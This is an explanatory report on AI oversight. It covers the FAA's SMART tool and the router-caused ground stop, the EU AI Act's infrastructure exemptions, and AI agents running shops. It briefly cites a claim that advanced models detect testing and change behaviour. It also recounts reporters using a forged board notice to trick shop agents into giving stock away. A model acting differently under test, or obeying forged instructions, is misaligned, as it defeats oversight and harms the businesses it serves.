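In autumn 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, introduced an AI tool for planning flights. Three days after extending the tool to the whole country, the FAA halted nearly all departures for more than four hours because the network that carries its radar and radio signals had become unreliable. Reporters asked that evening whether the AI was responsible, but officials traced the problem to a device that a contractor had just installed at a remote site in Arkansas. Unlike some power companies in Spain, which had no fault records to give investigators, the FAA's contractor had records, but it and the government disagreed about whether it had handed them over.

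### What SMART recommends

In June the FAA awarded a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company. The contract covers two linked systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Flow Management Data and Services will replace the FAA's ageing traffic-flow software. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) works within that system and uses predictive AI to recommend changes to routes and schedules. It draws on about 200 data streams, including the weather and the number of controllers on duty.

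Suppose airlines have scheduled 38 planes to land at an airport between five and six o'clock, but storms will cut its capacity to 30, so eight flights will have to land at another time. If SMART predicts this in the morning, it can recommend later departures or different routes, so that passengers wait in the terminal instead of circling in the air. Somebody still has to choose the eight flights. As with load shedding, that choice determines who bears the burden of a shortage, though the stakes are lower.

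The FAA is taking on more of that decision. Its announcement of the contract, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes SMART as a shared view that helps the agency and the airlines agree on routes and times. But WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, told senators that the agency needed to manage traffic itself and not let airlines "simply schedule however they want". Air Space Intelligence also sells planning software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. There is no sign that SMART favours those customers, but a rival whose flights were often among the eight could check this only if the FAA published how it shared out the delays.

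SMART doesn't give orders to air traffic controllers, who keep planes a safe distance apart. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describes the route that a recommendation takes. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and forward recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. From there they go to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. "The machine never makes a decision," Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, said in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

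### Nationwide after fifty days

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, promised to "slow roll" it and expected gradual improvements by the following summer, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The controllers' union said it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so couldn't judge its effect on controllers' work.

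On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the tool. They asked for its safety evaluations, the standards it would have to meet before the FAA used it elsewhere, and the plans for an initial 90-day evaluation. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that they also asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. They had also heard that the FAA told some frontline staff about SMART only days before the launch, and others not at all (FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to audit both new systems.

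The FAA announced on 10 November that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres, which direct planes at high altitude. That was 50 days after the launch, so a 90-day evaluation would not have finished. Ryan notes that the announcement didn't address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no "substantive information" showing that anyone had properly validated the system. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the agency declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

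Duffy defends SMART as essentially "dumb AI" that offers advice and leaves controllers in charge. He is partly right, because an error in a plan made hours ahead will usually cause a delay, and controllers can still keep the planes apart. A planning tool doesn't need the 15 years of research and verification that went into ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system with which the International Federation of Airworthiness has contrasted SMART. ACAS X tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft seconds before they might hit it. But SMART could still send too many flights through airspace where too few controllers are on duty, so Duffy's defence depends on staff noticing bad recommendations and rejecting them.

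### How to tell whether staff review the advice

When the FAA announced the expansion, it reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and it saved about 30 hours of flying in total. At that pace, staff had time to examine every change, but the figures are little evidence of how staff will cope when the software covers the whole country. The figures also omit the number of recommendations that staff rejected.

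Even a rejection rate would not be enough. Suppose SMART makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, of which 50 are bad, and staff reject 50. They might have examined every one carefully, or they might have approved nearly everything and turned down a few more or less at random:

| | Careful review | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected | 45 of 50 | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 5 of 950 | 47 or 48 of 950 |
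| Share of all recommendations accepted | 95% | 95% |

To tell these apart, experts from outside the FAA could judge a sample of recommendations without knowing what staff had decided, and compare their answers with the staff's. The agency could also insert faulty recommendations into simulator exercises and count how many the staff caught. A log of who approved each recommendation, how long they took and what information they had would show whether reviews were more hurried on busy days.

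The log would need to cover each stage separately. If local managers almost never reject the command centre's recommendations, it could be because colleagues have already removed the bad ones or because everyone assumes somebody else has checked them. Having three stages of approval also makes it harder to identify who is in charge, even though it makes it easier to believe that someone is.

The figures announced in November include no evidence of this kind. Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes one of the first airports to use SMART, has called for independently verified testing and for the FAA to tell the public what it finds. Publishing rejection rates and test results would give attackers little help, so security is a weak reason for withholding them.

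### From a router in Arkansas to a national halt

L3Harris Technologies, a defence contractor, owns and operates the network that links the FAA's radars, radios and control centres. It has been moving the network from copper to fibre-optic lines. At a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, this meant installing a device that lets older parts of the network communicate with newer ones. Juniper Networks, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), made the device. Most officials call the device a router, though HPE's chief executive says it is a different type of equipment.

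FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary account that Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. An L3Harris technician tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. He tried again on Friday 13 November, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre line kept the device from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", and the device sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

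The device had a broadcasting function, which sends messages across a network instead of to a single destination. Duffy described the result as a "loop of data", in which messages kept circulating. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A modern network can handle far more (Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*), but this traffic reached Cisco routers made in 2001, which the FAA says were due for replacement in 2006 (The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026)). A second Juniper device, which L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, three weeks earlier, began flooding the network too.

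Staff at the Indianapolis centre were the first to have trouble talking to flight crews. Radar and radio signals then became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centres and at several facilities that handle planes near airports. At 3:54 p.m. the FAA ordered a ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off. Some radars and radio frequencies still worked, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. L3Harris blocked data traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, the network stabilised, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, though not all because of the ground stop.

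Officials had thought the installation was safe partly because 68 earlier ones had gone well. But if each installation had an independent 1 in 100 chance of setting off such a flood, there would still be about an even chance of 68 successes in a row. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, which at that rate would cause about 36 floods. The FAA has now suspended the installations and turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

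### Why people suspected AI

The FAA had extended SMART nationwide three days before the ground stop, while lawmakers' questions about its testing were still unanswered. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) mentions that Microsoft had also had an outage earlier that week. On the evening of the failure, Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART could have contributed, because it only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where planes are (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). The next day, Bedford said the FAA had "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (Hindustan Times, *L3Harris, contractor that revamped Trump's Qatar-gifted jet, questioned by Sean Duffy*).

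Duffy spoke before anyone had established the cause, so he based his assurance on how the FAA had set SMART up. But the fault was in the telecommunications network, which software can overload without any connection to STARS or ERAM. Outsiders couldn't inspect the network's layout or traffic, so they had to take his word that SMART hadn't overloaded it.

Better evidence came over the following weeks from companies with a motive to disagree with him. L3Harris and the equipment makers were all trying to avoid blame, and blaming a new AI tool would have been convenient, yet they argued about routers and their configuration. The network had also recovered when L3Harris cut off the two sites. Together, these facts make it very unlikely that SMART was involved. The FAA could have offered similar reassurance much sooner by letting an independent engineer examine SMART's connections and report publicly.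 Its account of the ground stop would have been easier to believe if the agency had been more open about the tool beforehand.

### Competing accounts of the failure

L3Harris gave its explanation on 30 November, the evening before Bedford testified. Duffy appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. Cisco, which made the older routers, wrote its own report. *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes that report.

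| Party | Its account | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| FAA (Bedford) | The technician forced through a bad installation on a faulty fibre line | Why could one remote site disrupt 17 centres? |
| Transportation Department (Duffy) | L3Harris configured and placed a sound device in a way that made messages loop | Did anyone at the FAA check the configuration? |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse | Why did the earlier installations work? |
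| HPE | The device worked as the installer had configured it, with a broadcasting feature it didn't need | Had anyone warned L3Harris about that feature? |
| Cisco | L3Harris enabled broadcasting on devices at the edge of the network, where it didn't belong, and was slow to detect the trouble | Should its own routers have withstood the flood? |

The companies' accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. On a faulty line, a device with the wrong settings could flood older routers that would have worked with it under better settings. L3Harris could describe that as an incompatibility and HPE as a configuration error. HPE's statement that its device "functioned as it was configured" also doesn't establish that L3Harris should have avoided that configuration.

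L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, but HPE said it had received no such request (Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says*). Both statements may be true, since Hindustan Times cites people familiar with the matter who say L3Harris made the request to Cisco.

The more important disagreement is about who should have prevented the failure. Duffy called it "our vendor's error", but the FAA has a role in testing new equipment, and officials said the device had gone through a year of tests. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that officials also allowed the work on a busy Friday afternoon because they thought the site could have little or no effect on national air traffic. Bedford acknowledged that the failure had exposed a flaw in the network's design. Both men are asking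 Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control and its buildings, and blaming an old network and a poor contractor helps their case. Their account may still be right, but their interest in the funding is a reason to want somebody else to check it.

### Who holds the logs

Checking it requires the settings of the El Dorado device, the notes from the failed attempt in October and the network's logs from 13 November. Duffy told senators that the government had asked L3Harris for the logs and "they won't give them to us". L3Harris replied that it had provided full access and that FAA officials had started reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November.

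Both statements could be true. Officials who read logs on a contractor's premises have access to them but may not have a copy that they can search with their own tools, compare with the FAA's records or give to an outside expert. They also depend on the contractor to show them everything. FAA staff similarly examined the equipment at an L3Harris laboratory in Florida. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases had to fight their accuser for records that its supplier held, whereas here the accused company held the records and a government department said it couldn't get them.

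Nearly three weeks after the failure, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked Duffy, the official responsible for the FAA, whether the contract required L3Harris to hand over the logs. He said that he hadn't seen the exact wording, but "I can't mandate that they give it to us because they do own it", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*, which cites the news site Mediaite. A contractor can own a network and still have a duty to supply its records, so his department should have known by then what the contract required.

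The FAA also can't easily threaten to replace L3Harris, which has run the network since 2002, when a predecessor company won a 15-year contract worth $1.7 billion. Since then the FAA has paid more than $7 billion for work on the network. L3Harris billed it $950 million in fiscal 2026, more than the entire 12-year contract for SMART is worth. A replacement network may take several years, and Duffy said that changing contractors could introduce more risk. So although the FAA could keep planes on the ground within half an hour of the first trouble, it couldn't stop relying on L3Harris.

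On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and whether it broke its contract, misrepresented facts or submitted false claims. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also requested an audit of the FAA's oversight, which he admitted should have been better. An inquiry into L3Harris alone would have left the FAA's own role unexamined. Inspectors general work inside government departments but investigate independently and can subpoena a contractor's documents, so this one could settle the dispute over the logs.

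The FAA had similar trouble long before it used SMART. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights, and the FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed. Bedford told the House subcommittee that he didn't think the safeguards introduced after that outage had been effective (WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). In January 2023, the FAA halted departures nationwide after another contractor's staff accidentally deleted files from a system that warns pilots of hazards (The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop*).

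These failures were hard to understand even without AI involved. Several companies each knew about different parts of the network, and L3Harris controlled most of the evidence. The equipment's age made this worse. Few people would have expected a radio site in Arkansas to disturb routers across the country, and the technician couldn't see the fault in the line he was working on.

SMART, whose contract runs until 2038, could add a similar problem. After an accident, investigators would need to know what it had recommended, what data it had used and who had approved the change. If Air Space Intelligence held the only complete record, the FAA would again have to ask a supplier for evidence about its own product. The agency could avoid this by requiring the company to send it every recommendation, with the supporting data, as SMART produces it, and by keeping its own record of what staff decided.

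## The EU AI Act, public registers and what citizens can find out

Members of Congress had to write letters and wait to find out how the FAA had tested SMART. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out in advance what the makers and users of risky AI must record and who may see those records. For infrastructure, it gives regulators extensive access but the public very little.

### Duties on suppliers and operators

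The Act treats AI as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the Act as it has stood since July 2026. Aviation and railways come mainly under separate laws, so a European counterpart of SMART would probably fall outside this high-risk category. A lot of older automation is outside the Act, which covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. The relays that disconnected Spanish power stations at fixed voltages don't do this, and neither did Horizon.

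A safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this definition to exclude systems that serve only to improve performance, efficiency, automation or convenience, and it lets the supplier determine what a system is for. The supplier of the network company's model, which chooses which districts lose power in a shortage, could describe it as a tool for efficient load management. Another clause still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which would include a model that cut off people on ventilators. But the supplier is the first to judge whether that clause applies, and a regulator may never review the judgement.

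A supplier whose system does count as high-risk shares these duties with the operator:

| Duty | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically, and the operator keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Documentation | The supplier describes what the system optimises, the assumptions behind it and how it performed in tests |
| Human oversight | Trained staff can override the system and bring it to a safe stop |
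| Incident reports | The supplier reports a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 and most other serious incidents within 15 |
| Assessment before use | The supplier checks its own system against the requirements, without an independent body |

These duties would have helped in several of the earlier cases. A regulator can demand the documentation and training data, and can obtain the source code if other checks prove insufficient. After a serious incident, the supplier must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hamper an investigation.

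Six months is a short time to keep logs, though. The panel on the Iberian blackout took almost 11 months to produce its final report. Investigators would normally secure the logs soon after a blackout, but a resident who suspects that her district has fared badly for several winters may find that only the latest winter's records remain.

The two-day deadline also has a high threshold. Spain had its power back within 16 hours, so a company could argue that even a blackout on that scale was reversible. The company would still have to report any deaths or serious property damage that its system caused, unless another EU law already required equivalent reporting.

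None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private network company that installed its model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without keeping the required logs. Star observed that infrastructure grows on what is already there, so this exemption could matter for a long time. Lawmakers had a reasonable motive, since rebuilding working control systems is expensive and can cause failures. They could still have required the owners of older systems to keep logs, which rarely means redesigning a model.

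### What the Act leaves out for infrastructure

Three of the Act's provisions could help the resident find out what had happened to her or make the company consider its effects on her in advance. Critical infrastructure is an exception to all three:

| Provision | Most other high-risk uses | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Article 86) | People whom a decision significantly affects can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were | No such right |
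| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and companies providing public services must consider beforehand whom the system might harm | No such duty |
| Registration (Article 49) | The supplier enters the system in an EU database that is mostly open to the public | Registration only at national level |

The Omnibus didn't remove these exceptions. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, still excludes infrastructure from the right to an explanation. Osborne Clarke's copy contains the other two exceptions. Article 49 doesn't specify what a national entry must contain or whether the public may read it.

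Security is the main argument for the exceptions. If forty utilities used the same model, anyone who found a flaw in the model could use a public list to identify all forty as targets. Someone who repeatedly requested explanations might work out which substations the operator was least willing to lose. There is also a practical argument. Most AI in infrastructure controls equipment and does not make decisions about particular people, and a blackout could prompt millions of people to demand an explanation at once.

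These are good reasons for keeping technical details out of a public database, but much weaker reasons for dropping the impact assessment, because an operator submits its assessment to a regulator that must keep sensitive information confidential. The Act also requires suppliers of AI for policing and border control to register their systems in a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Police forces must carry out the impact assessment, and people can ask them for an explanation unless another law restricts that right. As a result, someone flagged by police software may have more rights under the Act than someone who loses electricity because of a model.

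The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the Act's own reasoning. When the Commission considers adding uses to the high-risk list, it must take into account whether people depend on the outcome and can't reasonably opt out. The resident can't opt out, because only one network supplies her home. The exceptions give her less help even though she is especially dependent on the system.

The registration rules also have the odd result that the public could look up an electricity company's harmless tools but not its dangerous ones. A supplier can conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The supplier must then enter the system in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure.

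The resident still has the right to complain to the national authority if she has grounds to think someone has broken the Act. But without a register entry to read or an explanation, she may not know that a model was involved. Operators must inform people when high-risk AI helps to make decisions about them. This duty covers infrastructure, but the network company could argue that it selected a district, not a person. Data protection law wouldn't help much either, because a model that ranks districts may not use her personal data.

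The impact assessment would have given her only limited help. According to the legal scholar Gill-Pedro, the European Parliament added it to the Act against opposition from member states, and critics have complained that it doesn't require meaningful engagement with the people affected. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. But even a basic assessment would make the network company write down who might suffer most in a power cut and how they could complain. A regulator could then ask the company why it had ignored the people it listed.

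### Public registers of algorithms

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have public registers that cover more ordinary government software. The Dutch government opened its national register in December 2022. An entry gives a system's purpose, the organisation responsible for it, its legal basis, the data it uses, how staff can intervene and any impact assessments. The British version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, divides this information into a short summary for the public and a longer record of the technical design, the human role in decisions and the risks.

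The Dutch register grew from about a hundred entries at its launch to roughly a thousand in 2025, but that growth doesn't show how complete it is. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that it had found 433 AI systems in 70 central government organisations, and that only 5 percent of the systems were in the register. Many were still experiments, so the register probably covered a larger share of the important systems. The auditors also found that the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

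In Britain, the government made the standard mandatory for central departments in early 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. Departments can have good reasons to omit a system, such as security, but it takes an independent auditor with access to the departments, rather than a reader, to tell an authorised omission from a neglected duty. As the Dutch figure shows, a citizen searching that country's register would have found hundreds of entries and had no way of knowing what was missing.

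Citizens can learn little about privately owned infrastructure from either register. Dutch water boards, the public bodies that manage flood defences and treat sewage, can list their algorithms, but neither country requires private electricity companies to list theirs. Where an entry exists, readers can find out what the system is and who is responsible for it, but not why it acted as it did in their own case.

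There is little evidence on who reads the entries. Before the British standard was published, the research company BritainThinks worked with 36 members of the public to find out what they wanted to know. This led to the standard's two layers, the more detailed of which is meant mainly for experts, journalists and other people with a particular interest. A register designed like this can work with only a few readers, as long as they know what to look for and can get an answer when they find a problem.

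Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists in the Netherlands, spent years obtaining the model that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. By running it, the reporters found that being a woman, a parent or a poor speaker of Dutch could raise a person's score. A short description in a public register would hardly have revealed this, because the model used 315 pieces of information about each person. The reporters relied on freedom of information law, which usually doesn't apply to private companies.

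### What people understand

Even if the network company published a full account of its model, readers might not know whether they had understood it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's 2002 experiments give some reason to think so. In the first, 16 graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after questions that tested whether they knew the mechanism. A second experiment with 33 undergraduates gave similar results.

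Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was strongest for devices with visible parts and much weaker for facts, such as capital cities, and for procedures and the plots of films. People can easily check whether they remember a capital, but they seldom have to explain how a lock works, and seeing its parts makes them feel that they know. Most of an electricity grid's mechanism is hidden, so people may be less overconfident about it than about a zip.

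Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues reported in 2022 that people believed they understood human decisions better than algorithmic ones, although they couldn't really explain either. People seem to assume that others decide much as they do. The resident may prefer the engineers' old list to the model partly because she overestimates how well she understands engineers, but the list still has the advantage that she can read it.

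Making people aware of their ignorance doesn't necessarily change what they want. A 2013 study found that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated its experiments with more than 1,000 people in 2021, participants again admitted that they understood less than they had thought, but their positions didn't become more moderate. A company shouldn't expect residents to accept its choices just because they find the grid complicated.

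Explanations of AI can also give people a false sense of understanding. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training how much each input had raised or lowered a model's predictions. In sessions with 40 participants and an online study with 107, people felt they understood how the model worked in general, but became less sure when questioned about it. Across several experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people use a model to estimate the prices of flats. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions but worse at noticing when it made a serious mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Showing control-room staff more of a model may therefore make its errors harder for them to spot.

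### Whether explanations make decisions seem legitimate

People might judge a decision differently if they receive an explanation, even one they don't fully understand. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in the Netherlands with two imaginary cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. His results, published in 2023, showed that explaining the outcome increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection. But the effect was not consistent across the two cases, so an explanation that reassures visa applicants may do little for people accused of fraud.

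The amount of information also matters. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students whose work other students had graded, with an algorithm adjusting the marks. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of how the adjustment worked. Also showing them the raw marks and the calculation removed this benefit. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups use an algorithm to divide goods among themselves, which is closer to sharing out electricity in a shortage. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not by itself make the division seem fairer, and explaining the results sometimes made it seem less fair. Letting the group change the division consistently made it seem fairer.

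Who makes a decision may matter more than how well anyone explains it. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany about ways of setting the EU's budget. Respondents tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. When politicians decided with AI's help, respondents rated the process and the results about as highly as under the existing system, in which politicians decide without AI, but they thought the existing system gave citizens more of a say.

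These studies all measure opinions, mostly about invented or minor decisions, and none studied people whose power was cut off in winter. They also can't establish whether the decisions were legitimate. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave users of a nutrition app a real explanation of its advice, an empty one that conveyed no information, or none. The empty explanation seemed to produce about as much trust as the real one. With only 30 participants, the study can't rule out a difference, but it supports Stone and Mittelstadt's warning against treating acceptance as legitimacy. A company that tested its explanations only by customer satisfaction might well choose the empty ones.

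The experiments therefore don't undermine the duty to explain that Lazar argues for, because that duty depends on what people are owed, not on how they feel afterwards. But they suggest that explanations for individuals should be short and come with a way to change the outcome, and that the full account should go to someone who can use it.

### Relying on people who check

Most people have never read an aircraft's maintenance records, but they board the plane because they believe qualified inspectors have. This trust is reasonable if the inspectors know their subject, don't depend on the airline's goodwill, and would probably find a problem if there were one. A citizen can judge these three things more easily than an engine or a machine-learning model.

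Suppose Parliament has decided that no district may lose power twice before its neighbours have lost it once. An inspector picks 300 past power cuts at random from the company's logs and checks whether each one followed the rule. If 1 percent of all cuts broke it, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The resident needs to know only how large the sample was, what the inspector found and who chose the sample, because the calculation would not hold if the company had chosen it.

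The best evidence on what makes such checks work comes from factories in Gujarat, India. State rules required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The others got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that another team might repeat the measurements. Auditors chosen by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with no change in the legal limits.

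Measuring smoke is easier than judging a model. The experiment also introduced several changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. It is still evidence against the AI Act's reliance on suppliers to assess their own infrastructure systems, because self-assessment gives them even more influence over the result than the plants in Gujarat had. The Act lets the Commission require independent assessment later, after considering whether enough qualified bodies exist. If assessors are scarce, it makes sense to begin with the riskiest systems, which should include any model that can cut off a city's electricity.

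An auditor can check whether a company followed a rule but has no special claim to decide whose hardship should count for more. Citizens' assemblies and juries, in which a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and deliberates, are better suited to that question. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether AI should favour accuracy or explainability when it can't fully achieve both. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) report that jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as highly. The juries weren't asked about electricity, and 36 people can't speak for a country. But they made distinctions that a single rule for all AI would miss, and a legislature could use a similar jury to help decide whose electricity should be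 cut first.

Someone also has to check the intermediaries, because even a regulator can have a stake in the result, as Spain's did after the blackout. Journalists and rival experts can test an inspector's work if she publishes her methods and findings. If she reports only to the company and the ministry, residents have to trust her without evidence, as they did the model.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) rates six such arrangements on a four-point scale, from "strong" and "adequate" to "strained" and "failing". The legitimacy rating depends on whether the people subject to a system get public reasons they could reasonably accept. The accountability rating follows Bovens's definition and depends on whether an independent forum has actually enforced anything. Rost rates American sentencing tools such as COMPAS as strained on both counts, mainly because trade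 secrets prevent scrutiny. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI rates as adequate on legitimacy and strong on accountability. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, holds advisory meetings in public and can take a device off the market.

By the same tests, the AI Act's rules for infrastructure would do better on accountability than on legitimacy once they apply, because a regulator can question the network company and order changes, but nobody has to give the resident a reason. Rost's ratings are one person's judgement of six cases. As Rost acknowledges, they can't show whether weaker oversight comes from more capable AI or from newer, less developed institutions.

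Rost also argues that disclosure works for a tool like COMPAS, where the barrier is legal secrecy, but not for the most advanced models, some of which can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. An inspector who tested such a model before a utility installed it might see only its best behaviour. Records of what it did during real shortages would be better evidence, but she would need several winters of them to compare how it treated different districts.

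## Businesses run by AI agents

Two companies have begun putting AI agents in charge of small businesses to see how AI behaves in real use rather than in tests. The agents try to make a profit over weeks or months, using tools such as email, a web browser and a price list. The businesses so far include an office fridge, a gift shop and a café, where most mistakes have minor consequences.

### Project Vend

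Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, set up their first AI-run shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

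The shop lost money. Claudius didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a drink that cost $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

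Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the project's second phase, in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, check suppliers' prices in a browser and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. Anthropic also instructed it to research price and delivery time before answering a request. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

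The second phase replaced the first as a measure of what agents can do in a shop. The improvement came partly from better models, but Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and its staff grew tired of haggling. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the office shop now runs about as well as humans could run it, but this is the assessment of its operator, Andon Labs. The agents had done much worse with customers who set out to trick them. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom, they presented a forged document in which a board suspended all for-profit sales. The agents accepted it and made everything free. The reporters eventually got the entire stock for nothing, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

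### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a credit card. Luna hired decorators, chose the stock, set prices and interviewed job applicants. Two human employees opened the shop, filled the shelves and watched for thieves. Andon Labs still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

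The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By September only $60,000 of the original budget remained, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to ask by telephone. Shoppers who have to ask can't easily compare prices or tell whether the previous customer got a lower one.

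Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini, also opened in April. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating, while baristas made the coffee and served customers. By early May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days ordered bread too late to make sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

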